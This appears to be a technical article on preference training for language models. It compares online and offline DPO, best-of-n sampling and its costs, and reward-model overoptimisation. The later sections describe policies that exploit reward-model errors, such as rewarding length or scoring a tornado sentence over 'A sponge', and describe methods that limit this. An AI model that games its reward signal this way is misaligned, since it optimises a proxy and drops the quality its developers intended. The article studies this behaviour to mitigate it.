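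Fresh sampling also caused some problems. In mathematics, online DPO could collapse into very short responses if the researchers didn't also refresh the reference policy. The policy's word choices also became much less varied in the online and semi-online mathematics runs. On open-ended instructions, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues partly corrected for this by using a length-adjusted score to choose which version of each model to keep. Training on these instructions alone also reduced Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, so a model can score better on the reward model while getting worse at other tasks.

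The policy itself is another limit. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference training mainly as a way of reshaping what a model already does, since it can use only the responses that the model produces. For example, if every attempt at one of the skipped mathematics problems is wrong, even a perfect checker has no correct response to prefer.

### Judging may be easier than writing

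Tang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current model is itself important. Swamy and colleagues object that this does not explain how the new responses help when a reward model trained on the old labels scores them. They propose that the benefit comes from learning the reward model first, because on many tasks a good reward model is simpler than a model that writes good responses. They call this difference a generation-verification gap.

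A maze is one of their examples. To judge a route, it is enough to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To find a route, a policy needs to know which way to turn at every junction. Writing text has a similar structure, because a language model produces one word (more exactly, one token) at a time. A reward model only has to score the finished response, but a policy has to give the first word a probability that reflects the rewards of all the responses that could follow it. If we leave out the reference policy and set β = 1, the value of a next word is

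Q(word) = log Σ exp(r(response)),

where the sum runs over every response that continues from that word. The best policy chooses each word with a probability proportional to exp(Q).

In a simple example, each response has two words. If the first word is x, the two possible endings have rewards of 2 and 0. If it is y, both endings have a reward of 1. Q(x) is log(e² + 1) = 2.13 and Q(y) is log(2e) = 1.69, so the best policy starts with x about 61% of the time. This probability depends on all four rewards. For a 50-word summary, the sum inside the logarithm covers more responses than anyone could list, even if the rule for judging them is short.

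DPO has to learn these word-by-word values directly from the comparisons, whereas online training learns a reward model from them and works out the rest by computation. Swamy and colleagues note that neural networks tend to find simple functions from fewer examples, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. A reward model trained on limited data will therefore tend to be fairly simple. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward function, whereas DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labels equally well but aren't best for any simple reward function. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because training a reward model first adds no information about the labellers but makes the existing information easier to use when labels are few.

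To test the idea, they trained Pythia models, a family of open models, on the TL;DR summarisation data. The reward model and the offline policy started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt in one batch, and the reward model supplied the best and worst. All runs used the DPO loss with the same settings. The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference gives these win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge:

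| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

For the smaller model, a second pass through the comparisons with offline DPO added 2.5 points. Running online DPO for the same number of steps instead added 9.6 points, with no new labels. The reward model had evidently learned something useful from the comparisons that offline training had not.

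Further experiments counted against other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rate by only about half a point, which suggests that extra responses don't help merely by making the optimisation easier. If reward models were simply better at using varied data, the gap should shrink on a narrow dataset. Swamy and colleagues built one from the fine-tuned model's own summaries, with GPT-4o as the labeller, and a round of online DPO still raised the offline policy's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%. They regard a missing KL penalty as a contributing factor, but argue that it can't fully explain the gap because their online and offline runs used the same regularisation.

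More direct evidence also suggests that judging is simpler here. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Reward models also predicted held-out labels better than policies trained on the same comparisons, which agrees with Tang's finding about proxy models.

Two of the tests remove the difference in difficulty between judging a summary and writing one. In the first, the model had to summarise each post in two words. A policy with so few choices to make is hardly more complicated than a judge, so online training should lose its advantage. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this only to 23.2%. The second test made judging harder by ranking summaries by ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words they share, in order, with a human-written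 summary that the model never sees. An accurate judge would have to know all those hidden summaries, and anyone who knew them could copy them out. Online DPO scored 0.352, compared with 0.354 for offline DPO and 0.358 after a second offline pass.

Both results fit the explanation, but other theories could predict them too, because neither test isolates the effect of the judge's simplicity. A fixed dataset covers two-word summaries much better than long ones because there are far fewer of them, so a coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help any policy.

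The explanation also implies that the advantage of online training should vanish with unlimited comparisons, because DPO would then have enough data to learn every word-by-word value. But when Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the TL;DR data, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points, larger than in the comparison above. They suggest that learning to write good summaries directly would take far more labels than the dataset contains. That is possible, but a constant gap can't confirm that more labels would eventually close it.

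### When the models are too limited

The argument so far assumes that the reward model can represent what labellers want. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when it can't, or when the policy is too limited to represent the best behaviour. They compare DPO with the two-stage method of fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their first set of results assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, so any difference comes from what the networks can represent:

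| What the networks can represent | Which method does better |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | RLHF and DPO are equal |
| The true reward, but not the best policy | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, online or offline |
| The best policy, but not the true reward | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| Neither, with equal limits on both | RLHF and offline DPO are equal, and online DPO can beat both |
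| Neither, with unequal limits | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

In the second row, RLHF learns the right reward and then finds the best policy that the network can express. DPO finds the policy that best fits the comparisons, which may not be the one that writes the best responses. In the third row, a weak reward model distorts the labels before the policy learns from them. This could happen when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. The theory assumes that online DPO receives true labels for its new responses, so its advantage in the fourth row does not apply to a team with fixed labels.

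In the second set of results, which concerns limited labels, the theory supports Swamy's argument. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-word responses in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the error shrinks in proportion to k log(d)/n for a well-chosen reward model and d/n for DPO. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the errors are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. DPO doesn't benefit from the simple reward because the value of the first word also depends on what the reference policy is likely to generate next, which brings in the other features. Achieving the k log(d)/n rate requires a computationally hard search over sets of features. A practical version has an error bound of √(k log(d)/n), which falls more slowly as labels accumulate.

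The researchers checked the theory on GPT-2 Large, an older model with 774 million parameters, using another model as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but online DPO did better when they restricted the reward model instead. They also trained reward models and DPO policies on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons and tested how well each recovered the preferences. The reward models did better than the DPO policies as labels became scarcer.

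For a team with few labels, this favours fitting a reward model, provided the model is good enough. Shi and colleagues argue that whichever method learns the better reward, explicitly or through the policy, is the better method. A team could compare the two on held-out labels, but this check has limits because Tang's proxy models became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data.

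## Drawing many responses and keeping the best

A team with a good reward model can use best-of-n sampling instead of training the policy. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. The team can start as soon as it has the reward model. We assume for now that the reward model ranks responses exactly as the labellers would. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the reward model is imperfect, too large an n makes the responses worse.

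### How much better the best response is

Suppose we compare the best of n responses with one fresh response from the same policy. All n + 1 responses are independent draws, so each is equally likely to be the best. The fresh response therefore wins with probability 1/(n + 1), and the best-of-n response wins with probability n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that ties can only lower this figure. For example, if a policy has only two possible responses, each with probability 50%, the win rate never exceeds 75% (counting a tie as half a win), because half the time the fresh response is the better of the two and the best-of-n response can at most tie.

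The win rate doesn't measure how much better the chosen response is. If the rewards of the policy's responses follow a normal distribution, the best of n responses has a reward that is on average roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. This approximation is too high for small n (it gives 1.67 for n = 4, where the exact value is 1.03), but it shows how slowly the gain grows with n.

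Best-of-n also has a KL divergence from the reference policy, because it returns good responses more often than the reference policy does. Let q be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. Best-of-n returns that response if it is one of the n draws and the other n − 1 are all worse, so its probability is

π_ref(response) × n × q^(n−1).

The logarithm of the ratio between the two policies is then log n + (n − 1) log q. For the response that best-of-n returns, q is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average of its logarithm is −1/n. This gives

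KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This formula assumes that the same response never comes up twice, but for years researchers used it as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it is an upper bound. In the two-response example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. Even at an n of about 20, the formula was also clearly too high for some real prompts with few plausible answers, such as a question about the capital of France. For long responses it is nearly exact. If anything, then, published comparisons that rely on the formula make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

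The table assumes normally distributed rewards and a cost of a tenth of a cent to write and score one response.

| n | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Expected gain (standard deviations) | Largest possible gain at this KL | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.4 cents |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 6.4 cents |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 5.93 | 3.25 | 3.44 | $1.02 |

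The policy that maximizes the standard objective gets the largest possible gain for its KL divergence. When rewards are normally distributed, it raises the average reward by 1/β standard deviations at a KL divergence of 1/(2β²), so its gain is √(2 × KL) standard deviations. Best-of-n achieves more than 90% of this gain in every row.

Best-of-n's win rate is even closer to the best possible. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out the highest win rate any policy can have at a given KL divergence. Best-of-n is less than one percentage point below it, and the gap is largest at n = 2. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, add that best-of-n is exactly the best policy under the standard objective if the reward is log q and β is 1/(n − 1). On this logarithmic scale, moving from the 1st percentile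 to the 10th raises the reward as much as moving from the 10th to the top, so best-of-n does more to avoid bad responses than to find exceptional ones.

### Why large gains are unaffordable

Except at very small n, the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many responses. The largest test by Gao and colleagues used 60,000 responses per prompt and reached only about 10 nats. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion responses per prompt.

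Trained policies often move much further from their reference policy. The HyPO summarisation policy, for example, ended up 49 nats away. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so that distance doesn't make the HyPO policy as good as the best of 10²¹ summaries. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, and they can build up over many training steps. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised.

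Comparing the methods at equal reward avoids this problem. To gain 6 standard deviations, the best policy under the standard objective needs a KL divergence of 18 nats, and once trained it produces each answer with a single draw. Best-of-n would need over 500 million draws for every answer. Both figures assume that rewards stay normally distributed that far from the average. So best-of-n takes little compute when the goal is a gain of one or two standard deviations, but larger gains require changing the model's parameters.

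Two variants get more out of each draw. The first keeps drawing until a response scores above some threshold. If a quarter of responses pass, this takes four draws on average. Formulas from Beirami and colleagues give it a win rate of 87.5%, compared with 80% for best-of-4. But its KL divergence is 1.39 nats, more than twice that of best-of-4. Best-of-10 has almost the same divergence and wins 91% of the time, so the threshold method wins more often for a given amount of computing power, while best-of-n wins more often for a given KL divergence.

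The second variant selects after each part of the response rather than at the end. Suppose a response has ten sentences, each with a 50% chance of being good. The better of two complete responses has 5.9 good sentences on average. Drawing two versions of each sentence and keeping the better one takes about the same amount of computation but gives an average of 7.5 good sentences. Matching that by selecting among complete responses would take 12 of them. Beirami and colleagues report that selecting in blocks generally reaches a similar trade-off with a tenth as many samples. However, the scorer must be able to score an unfinished response, and in real text the quality of one sentence depends on the others.

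### Soft best-of-n

The only setting in ordinary best-of-n is n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a second, the temperature λ. The method still draws and scores n responses, but picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/λ). A λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large λ gives a random draw from the reference policy.

As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches π*, the best policy under the standard objective with β = λ. In the earlier example, β = 0.5 raised the share of response a from 20% to 65%. Soft best-of-n with λ = 0.5 produces that response 32% of the time with two draws, 57% with ten and 64% with a hundred. Ordinary best-of-n overshoots 65%, producing response a 89% of the time with ten draws and almost always with a hundred.

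The paper proves that the KL divergence between π* and the soft best-of-n policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most

(1/n) × sinh²(1/(2λ)).

With λ = 0.5 this is 1.4/n, so 100 draws bring it below 0.014 nats. With λ = 0.1 the bound is about 5,500/n, so strong optimisation still requires very many samples. Soft selection also has a lower expected reward than ordinary best-of-n for the same n. It is useful when a team wants a particular balance between reward and drift, especially if there are few possible responses. In the paper's example with three outcomes, ordinary best-of-n stays well short of the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n reaches about 50. This is consistent with the result of Gui and colleagues, which concerns win rates and assumes very many possible responses.

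### Training a policy to imitate best-of-n

Developers can also use best-of-n to train a model, so that a single response resembles the best of n responses from the original model. This is called best-of-n distillation. The most direct method is to fine-tune on the winning responses, but this barely improved the model in Gui and colleagues' experiments. It also discards the information in the losing responses.

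Their method, BoNBoN, draws eight responses to each prompt and keeps the best and the worst. It combines imitation of the best response with the IPO loss. In ordinary IPO the target margin depends on β, which developers have to choose by experiment. Here the best-of-n formula gives the target directly:

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

For n = 8 this is 18.2. The imitation term keeps the probability of the best response from falling, which often happens when a loss depends only on the margin.

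Gui and colleagues tested this on dialogue and summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, treating a reward model's judgements as the ground truth. In dialogue, BoNBoN won about 85% of comparisons with the starting model, close to the theoretical 88.9% for best-of-8. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates, but only by changing the model much more, in some cases nearly doubling the length of its responses.

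BoNBoN samples only once, from the starting model, so Gui and colleagues suggest that the advantage of online training may be artificial, but they didn't compare BoNBoN with an online method. Experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues count against the idea. Offline DPO on the starting model's best and worst responses achieved only about half the gain from online training. One round of distillation can at most match best-of-n from the model that wrote the responses, whereas an online run keeps sampling from the model as it improves.

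BOND uses repeated rounds to get past this limit. Taking the best of n draws from a policy that already behaves like best-of-n is equivalent to taking the best of n² original draws. If each round succeeded perfectly, ten rounds of best-of-2 would match best-of-1,024, and twenty would match the best of about a million. The equivalent n grows exponentially with the number of rounds, while the number of samples grows only linearly. When Sessa and colleagues trained a summarisation model this way, its reward kept rising after single-round versions with n = 4, 8 and 16 had levelled off.

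The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three responses per prompt at each step: one from the policy and two from the anchor, a slowly updated copy of the policy. It trains the policy to imitate the better anchor response and penalises the policy's own response by log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses. A response of median quality has a one-in-four chance of scoring below both, so its average penalty is log 2, which matches the ideal reward of log q at q = 0.5. On Gemma 7B, an open Google model, J-BOND achieved a higher reward at a given KL divergence than ordinary policy-gradient training at any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models.

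Some distillation methods lose more quality than others. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-100 sampling with several trained policies on Reddit summaries, judging them with a larger reward model than the one used in training. Best-of-100 had the highest win rate at every sampling temperature, and the paper's own distilled policy came closest. That policy clearly beat standard PPO at low temperatures, where the model mostly writes its most likely words, and roughly equalled it at high ones. BoNBoN and DPO did much worse at high temperatures.

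Results from robot control are less encouraging. In *Generative Value Classifier* (2026), best-of-n succeeded 96% of the time on one task after 500,000 training steps, while policies trained to output a high-value action directly succeeded 78% to 90% of the time. The best of these caught up after a million steps. On a harder task, best-of-n reached 91%, and the researchers found no setting at which the direct policy worked. *FASTER* (2026) also found that distillation did substantially worse than selecting among candidates. It attributed this to the scorer changing as the robot learns, which keeps changing what the policy is trained to output. A fixed reward model for text doesn't cause that problem, so distillation may hurt language models less.

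### When training pays for itself

Training is a one-off expense, while best-of-n costs extra for every answer. The break-even number of answers is

training cost / (cost of a best-of-n answer − cost of an answer from the trained policy).

The summarisation experiment by Amini and colleagues gives a rough estimate of when training becomes cheaper than best-of-n. They trained for 10,000 episodes and used 200 reference responses per prompt to estimate how a response ranks. If every episode had a different prompt, they would have needed 2 million scored reference responses. Suppose each training episode costs as much as ten more responses, because the program also has to update the model. The total is then equivalent to 2.1 million responses, or $2,100 at a tenth of a cent each. Best-of-100 costs 10 cents per answer and the trained policy costs 0.1 cents, so training pays for itself after about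 21,000 answers. Compared with best-of-4, the trained policy saves only 0.3 cents per answer, so it takes 700,000 answers to break even.

These numbers depend heavily on the setup. In a simpler task, Amini and colleagues got competitive results with 32 reference responses per prompt, which would reduce the first figure to about 4,200 answers. Ten training runs to find good settings could reuse the same reference responses, but would raise the first figure to about 30,000. A popular chatbot quickly passes any of these figures, but a team that needs a few hundred very good answers may never reach them. The calculation also assumes the two sets of answers are equally good, but best-of-100 was still better in the experiment.

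Training has an advantage over best-of-n when scoring is expensive, because the trained policy no longer needs a score for each answer. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a different kind of generative model, and finds that training saves compute overall after relatively few samples in protein design, where scoring takes most of the compute. Best-of-n is easier to adapt when preferences change. As *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out, it only requires updating the reward model, while a trained policy needs another training run.

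Best-of-n can be too slow to use, regardless of cost. A program can draw the n responses in parallel, but it can't show the user the first word until it has finished and scored them all. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) ruled out best-of-n in a live voice system for this reason. It instead took the lowest-scoring turns from real conversations, generated alternatives, and trained the model with DPO on the best and worst candidates.

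A team can also train the policy and then use best-of-n. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes methods that train a model for this use by applying the loss to the response that best-of-n selects. As n grows, such a model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, because only one of the n draws has to be good.

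## What goes wrong when a fixed reward model is queried heavily

The previous section's case for best-of-n assumed a reward model that ranks responses exactly as the labellers would. Real reward models make mistakes, and a long search tends to find them. In one test, Gao and colleagues gave a policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the response with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". With 100 draws, it was a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The gold model also made mistakes. With 30,000 draws, the top-scoring response was a definition of a pothole, and its gold reward was 0.55, higher than that of "A sponge".

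Results for a single prompt jump around like this, but the gold reward averaged over many prompts follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reported the same pattern earlier, in mathematics. The team trained one model to write solutions to school problems and another, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. The verifier learned from 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems, which a program labelled by checking the final answer. On new problems, the verifier picked the solution it rated highest from many candidates. With models of 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose until there were about 400 candidates, then began to fall, even though the verifier had learned from some 750,000 labelled solutions. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually turns up wrong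 solutions that the verifier rates highly. They used 100 candidates in most of their tests, which gave most of the benefit.

### How selection favours errors

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of a response with a given score, measured from the average, is then

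score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

In this example, quality and error each make up half the score on average. The best of 64 responses has an average score of 3.3, of which about 1.65 is quality and 1.65 is error. The best of 1,024 averages 4.6, with 2.3 from each. Each extra draw increases both the average quality and the amount by which the score overstates it.

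Whether quality keeps improving depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose half of a policy's responses are good, with a quality of 1, and the other half are bad, with a quality of 0. We compare two kinds of error. The first is again normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The second exceeds any positive number x with probability 1/(1 + x)³. Its standard deviation is slightly smaller, at 0.87, but it exceeds 5 about once in 216 responses, compared with about once in 3.5 million for the normal error. The table shows what share of the highest-scoring responses are good.

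| Responses kept | Good, with normal error | Good, with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Top half | 69% | 88% |
| Top 10% | 87% | 79% |
| Top 1% | 95% | 65% |
| Top 0.1% | 97% | 57% |
| Top one in a million | 99.5% | 51% |

With the heavy-tailed error, mild selection works very well and strong selection is almost useless. To get into the top 0.1%, a response needs a score above about 9.5. A good response needs an error of about 8.5 to reach that score, and a bad one needs about 9.5. The larger error is only slightly rarer, so being good hardly helps. With normal errors, an error one point larger would be much rarer, so being good would help much more.

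Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the reward model's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of the selected responses returns to that of unselected ones as the required score rises. They name the effect after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

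### Why a KL penalty may not help

Kwa and colleagues also show that a KL penalty can't protect a policy from the reward model's errors when these are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the scores of the reference policy's responses have such a tail, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average score above the target and a divergence below the limit.

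Their proof builds such a policy, and we can build one for the example above. The new policy behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise picks a response that scores above 1,000. Those responses average about 1,500, so the policy's average score rises by 15. Only about one in a billion of the reference policy's responses scores above 1,000, so the KL divergence is roughly 0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻⁹), or 0.15 nats after a small correction. If the policy instead picks a response that scores above a million, but does so only once in every 100,000 responses, the average score again rises by 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Hardly any responses have changed, so the average quality is almost the same as before.

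Light-tailed scores make this impossible. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy can raise its average score by at most √(2 × KL), which is 0.55 at 0.15 nats and 0.02 at 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit if quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit.

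Their theorem for heavy tails shows that bad policies with high scores and low divergence exist, but training might not find them, and a bounded reward would rule them out. To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers scored 16,000 responses with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched directly for text with an extreme score, and the highest they found was 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Producing that text 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and add 13 nats of divergence, because the text was so improbable. The scores looked light-tailed in these tests, though a stronger search might find worse cases.

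Independent light-tailed errors should not make quality fall, yet it did fall in the experiments by Gao's group. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors depend on quality. In their example, quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, and has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tail is light. But a response that scores 6 is almost always a middling one with a large positive error, because only about one response in a billion has a true quality that high. As the required score rises, the expected quality returns to zero, the same as for unselected responses.

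### The shape of the decline

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure overoptimisation systematically, using the simulated human described in the first section. They optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against proxies of different sizes, with both best-of-n and PPO, and tracked the gold reward along the way. The curves are simplest as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The starting policy has an average gold reward of zero, and the gold reward R then follows

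best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d).

The constants a and b depend on both the method and the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the starting point and fits well only away from that point.

To find the peak of the best-of-n curve, we set its derivative, a − 2bd, to zero. This gives

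d = a/(2b), with a gold reward of a²/(4b).

For reinforcement learning the derivative is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gold reward of b × exp(a/b − 1).

With a = 1 and b = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws. At 10 nats, or about 60,000 draws, it falls to 1.16. For reinforcement learning with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.48 when d = 7.4, or 55 nats, and all of the gain is gone by about 400 nats.

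The position of the peak in reinforcement learning depends exponentially on a/b. Lowering b from 0.2 to 0.18 in the example moves the peak from 55 nats to 106. A team that estimated b with an error of 10% could stop training far too early or too late, so measuring quality during the run is safer than relying on a predicted stopping point.

Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so the decline was gentler. In reinforcement learning, *a* was almost the same for all proxy sizes. Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less. It didn't exploit the proxy any faster, since its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy score and gold reward was nearly the same.

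They think two kinds of error shape the curves. Random error explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start, as in the example with normal errors. It can't explain the later fall, which they blame mainly on responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after longer answers stop being better.

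### KL divergence as a limit and as a yardstick

PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to make it decline. A limit on KL divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be much too loose or too strict for the other. The two methods look much more alike when Gao and colleagues plot the gold reward against the proxy score. PPO at first got less gold reward than best-of-n for a given proxy score, but it reached a higher peak.

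Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the policy's proxy score at any given divergence from its starting point, but did not raise its gold reward. The penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so it worked like stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Stopping early can still matter a great deal. In a later summarisation experiment, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*) used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter policy against an ordinary reward model. With a KL penalty, the policy ended up 9 nats from the reference policy, and a judge model preferred its summaries to human-written ones 40.2% of the time. Without the penalty, it ended up 193 nats away, and its win rate was 7.2%.

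### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO can overoptimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models on the TL;DR summarisation data with DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC. They used three model sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, and seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

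For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs with a weak constraint mostly did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO barely declined. IPO was generally the most resistant, which agrees with the experiments by Agarwal's group.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao's group fit these results well when the win rate replaced the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The data therefore show that the win rate rises and then falls, but not which formula is right.

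Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the problem that response C illustrated in the section on fixed comparisons, which is that the loss does not limit how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the data. They trained a small network on a single comparison between two short sequences of actions. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the comparison and made both sequences in it less likely.

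For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward predicted the win rate. Weaker models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

### A limit for every selection method

A team that uses best-of-n might hope to avoid the decline by choosing among the draws more carefully. Huang and colleagues work out how much any such method could achieve. They measure the reward model's error, ε, as the root mean squared difference between its scores and the true rewards on responses from the reference policy. They compare the method's result with that of some good policy π*, and measure coverage by

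C = average of π*(response)/π_ref(response), over responses from π*.

If π* draws evenly from the best 1% of the reference policy's responses, for example, C is 100. For C of at least 16, they prove that every method has cases in which its expected true reward falls short of that of π* by at least

(1/4) × √(C × ε²).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, that is 0.125. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of only 0.05 could be wrong by 0.5 on every one of the best 1% of responses and exactly right on the rest, because 1% of 0.5² equals 0.05². More draws can't help, because they don't show where the errors are.

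Best-of-n has a further weakness. Leaving out constant factors, Huang and colleagues bound its shortfall, for rewards between 0 and 1, by

C × log(1/ε)/n + √(n × ε²).

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as those of π*. The second term grows because best-of-n can make a rare response up to n times as likely, which magnifies the effect of any error in its score. With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1.0 for n = 100, 0.4 for n = 700 and 1.0 again for n = 10,000. Rewards only go up to 1, so the bounds for n = 100 and n = 10,000 guarantee nothing. The researchers also construct cases in which the shortfall does grow like the second term.

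The best n depends on C and ε, which a team doesn't know and which vary from prompt to prompt. Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the lower limit on any method's worst-case shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the reward model ten times as accurate therefore reduces best-of-n's worst-case shortfall by a factor of about 4.6 and the lower limit by a factor of 10.

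The gap closes if π* never raises a response's probability, relative to the reference policy, by a factor much larger than C. This holds for tasks where answers are either right or wrong, and the best policy spreads its probability over the right answers in proportion to their probability under the reference policy. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then close to optimal.

### Selecting with caution

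Huang and colleagues propose the algorithm InferenceTimePessimism, which achieves the best possible rate in general. It replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of the ratio between the new and old probabilities and so penalizes making a rare response common far more heavily. The policy in the heavy-tail example, which picked one-in-a-billion responses 1% of the time, had a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 50,000.

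The policy with the best trade-off between score and chi-squared divergence multiplies the reference probability of each response by a weight,

weight = max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution, and λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm imitates this policy without any training:

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the λ for which the average weight is 1.
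3. Work out the largest possible weight, M = (highest possible score − λ)/β.
4. Draw responses again, or reuse the first batch as the researchers did in their experiments. Accept each in turn with probability weight/M, and return the first one accepted.
5. If none passes, return one ordinary response from the reference policy.

Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, the highest possible score is 1, and β = 0.2. The cut-off is λ = 0.4, which gives weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. M is 3, so each time the algorithm considers a response, it always accepts the one that scores 1.0, accepts the one that scores 0.6 a third of the time, and never accepts the others. Best-of-4 would always return the response that scores 1.0.

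The new algorithm and best-of-n differ most when there are many draws. When scores lie between 0 and 1, M can't exceed 1/β + 1, or 6 in this example, so no response becomes more than six times as likely as under the reference policy, apart from small sampling effects. Best-of-n with 10,000 draws can make a response nearly 10,000 times as likely. Extra draws therefore make the new algorithm more precise without making it favor high scores more strongly. For a given β, the proof guarantees a minimum quality however large n becomes. Reaching the best possible rate requires the right β, which again depends on the unknown C and ε.

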